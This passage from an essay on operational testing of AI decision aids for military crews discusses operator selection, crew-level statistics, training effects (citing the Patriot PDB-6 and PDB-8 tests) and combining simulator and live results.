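| 1 in 10 | 43% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 66% | 59 |

Finding only one disbeliever is also not much use, because testers can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effects of that person's other traits. The chance that eight operators include at least two disbelievers is only about 50%.

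These figures assume random selection. If commanders are half as likely to send a disbeliever, perhaps because such people complain about the software, the share of disbelievers among those sent falls from 20% to 11%, and the chance that a group of eight includes none rises to 39%. Taking everyone from one unit can be worse. Suppose one unit in five has taught all its operators to accept every label. A test with eight operators from a single unit then has an 80% chance of missing the habit, and using 80 operators from that unit would not change this.

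### The crew as the unit of analysis

Testers can make a small test look large by counting decisions. Eight crews that each judge 100 labels produce 800 decisions, but a crew that is too trusting on one label will probably be too trusting on the next. Testers can estimate how many independent decisions the data are worth with this formula:

effective number = total decisions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of decisions per crew, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same crew. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 800 decisions give about as much information as 73 independent ones. If the crews were right 70% of the time, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 3 if all 800 decisions were independent. In practice the margin is wider still, because eight crews are too few to estimate well how much crews differ.

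Giving each crew 1,000 labels instead of 100 raises the effective number only from 73 to 79. Doubling the number of crews to 16, with 100 labels each, raises it to 147. Testers short of money should therefore usually add crews before they add missions.

Crew members are not independent either. After the Vincennes accident, the Navy concluded that shipboard training must address team as well as individual performance, and Hawley and Mares (2007), writing about air defence, add that a crew is more than the sum of its members. A test with eight crews of four therefore provides closer to eight independent cases than 32. Placing one expert in an otherwise typical crew can change the crew's result, as moving one officer may have done on the Vincennes.

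With so few cases, even consistent results are uncertain. If all eight crews catch a planted error, testers can be 95% confident only that at least 69% of similar crews would. Suppose each crew works with and without the aid, and seven of the eight do better with it. If the aid made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so a count of crews alone would not meet the usual 5% threshold. The sizes of the gains might make the case stronger.

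### Training as a test condition

Poorly prepared crews cause a different problem from golden crews. Hawley and Mares report that before the PDB-6 test, the Patriot unit completed its training events but missed its individual and crew performance objectives. Testers then rewrote parts of the scenarios to work around the crews' weaknesses, and nobody could say whether a poor result came from the software, the crew or both. Hawley calls this a "hollow test", GAO's term for a test that is held but adds no knowledge of the system. In a 1990 review of a sample of operational tests, Hawley and a colleague found that poor preparation was one of the most frequent reasons why testers could not answer the test's questions from the data.

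Hawley proposes verifying before the test that crews can perform at the level the test requires. This conflicts with the aim of testing typical users if units will receive less training than the test crews. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. A test with only expert crews might not have exposed that gap.

A programme can resolve the conflict by training two groups of crews. One group receives the course that units will get, with the same instructors, handbooks and hours. The other trains until it reaches a set standard. The second group's results show what the system can do with proficient crews, and the difference between the groups shows how much performance is lost with the shorter course. This design requires twice as many crews for the same precision in each group, and the longer course may take months.

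Who trains the test operators matters as well as how many hours they train. A developer can explain why the aid mislabels timber lorries, but a unit may learn to use the aid from a sergeant who attended a two-day course. The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate the instructions that users receive, which is hard to do if the developer's staff stand behind the crew and answer questions.

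A mission can succeed even when training is inadequate. Patriot engaged all five targets in the operational test of its later PDB-8 software, which included flight tests in 2017. Yet DOT&E judged that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements. It had reached the same judgement in tests of three earlier versions, starting with PDB-6. Hawley's account suggests one reason the problem lasted. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, but the Army's independent evaluator believed it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training.

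Software can also change after the crew's course. Suppose the old version of the drone aid is right on 70% of labels at dusk and 95% in rain, and the new version swaps those figures. With equal numbers of labels in each condition, both versions are right 82.5% of the time. A crew that has learned to check labels at dusk and accept them in rain would now accept 30 wrong labels in every 100 in rain, up from 5.

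After a system is fielded, the services' test agencies test upgrades that materially change its performance, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. A programme office looking only at average accuracy might not consider an upgrade material. The Pentagon's 2024 manual requires test plans to state how often developers retrain a model, including during the test, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests, but it doesn't require a record of which version each crew learned. Keeping such a record would take almost no effort. Freezing the software from the first day of training until the end of the test has a bigger drawback, because the programme may end up testing a version it no longer intends to field.

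### Choosing operators and paying for it

Testers can randomly select crews from the units that will receive the aid. They should draw whole crews, because people who have never worked together may communicate badly for reasons unrelated to the aid. They should also publish how many crews commanders withdrew and why, because the selection is no longer random if commanders can replace anyone. The main drawbacks are that units lose crews they had planned to use and the test budget has to cover more travel and more failed runs.

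**Graded experience.** Some units already sort their operators by skill. Hawley and Mares describe an air-defence battalion whose gunnery certification is divided into basic, intermediate and advanced skills. Suppose half of the force's crews are at the basic level, 35% at the intermediate and 15% at the advanced, and they find 62%, 76% and 88% of launchers with the aid. The weighted average for the force is 71%, well below the 88% that testing only advanced crews would suggest. But splitting 12 crews evenly across the three levels leaves four in each, enough to reveal only large differences between levels.

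Simulation alone does not count as an operational test under American law, as PolicyRisk notes, but a large simulator sample can make a small live test more informative. Suppose 40 crews find an average of 72% of launchers in a simulator. Eight of those crews also do live missions, and their average falls from 74% in the simulator to 66% on the range. Subtracting the same 8 percentage points from the 40-crew average gives an estimate of 64% for live performance.

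The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts which crews will do well on the range. If scores vary equally in both settings and their correlation is 0.8, the combined estimate is about as precise as a live test of 15 crews. At a correlation of 0.5 the simulator adds no precision, and below that the correction makes the estimate less precise. Testers also have to build and validate the simulator, which may cost more than several live missions, though they can reuse it after each software update.

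The eight live crews should be chosen at random from the 40. If the programme office sends its most experienced crews to the range, and their performance drops less than other crews' would outside the simulator, a correction based on their results will be too small for everyone else.
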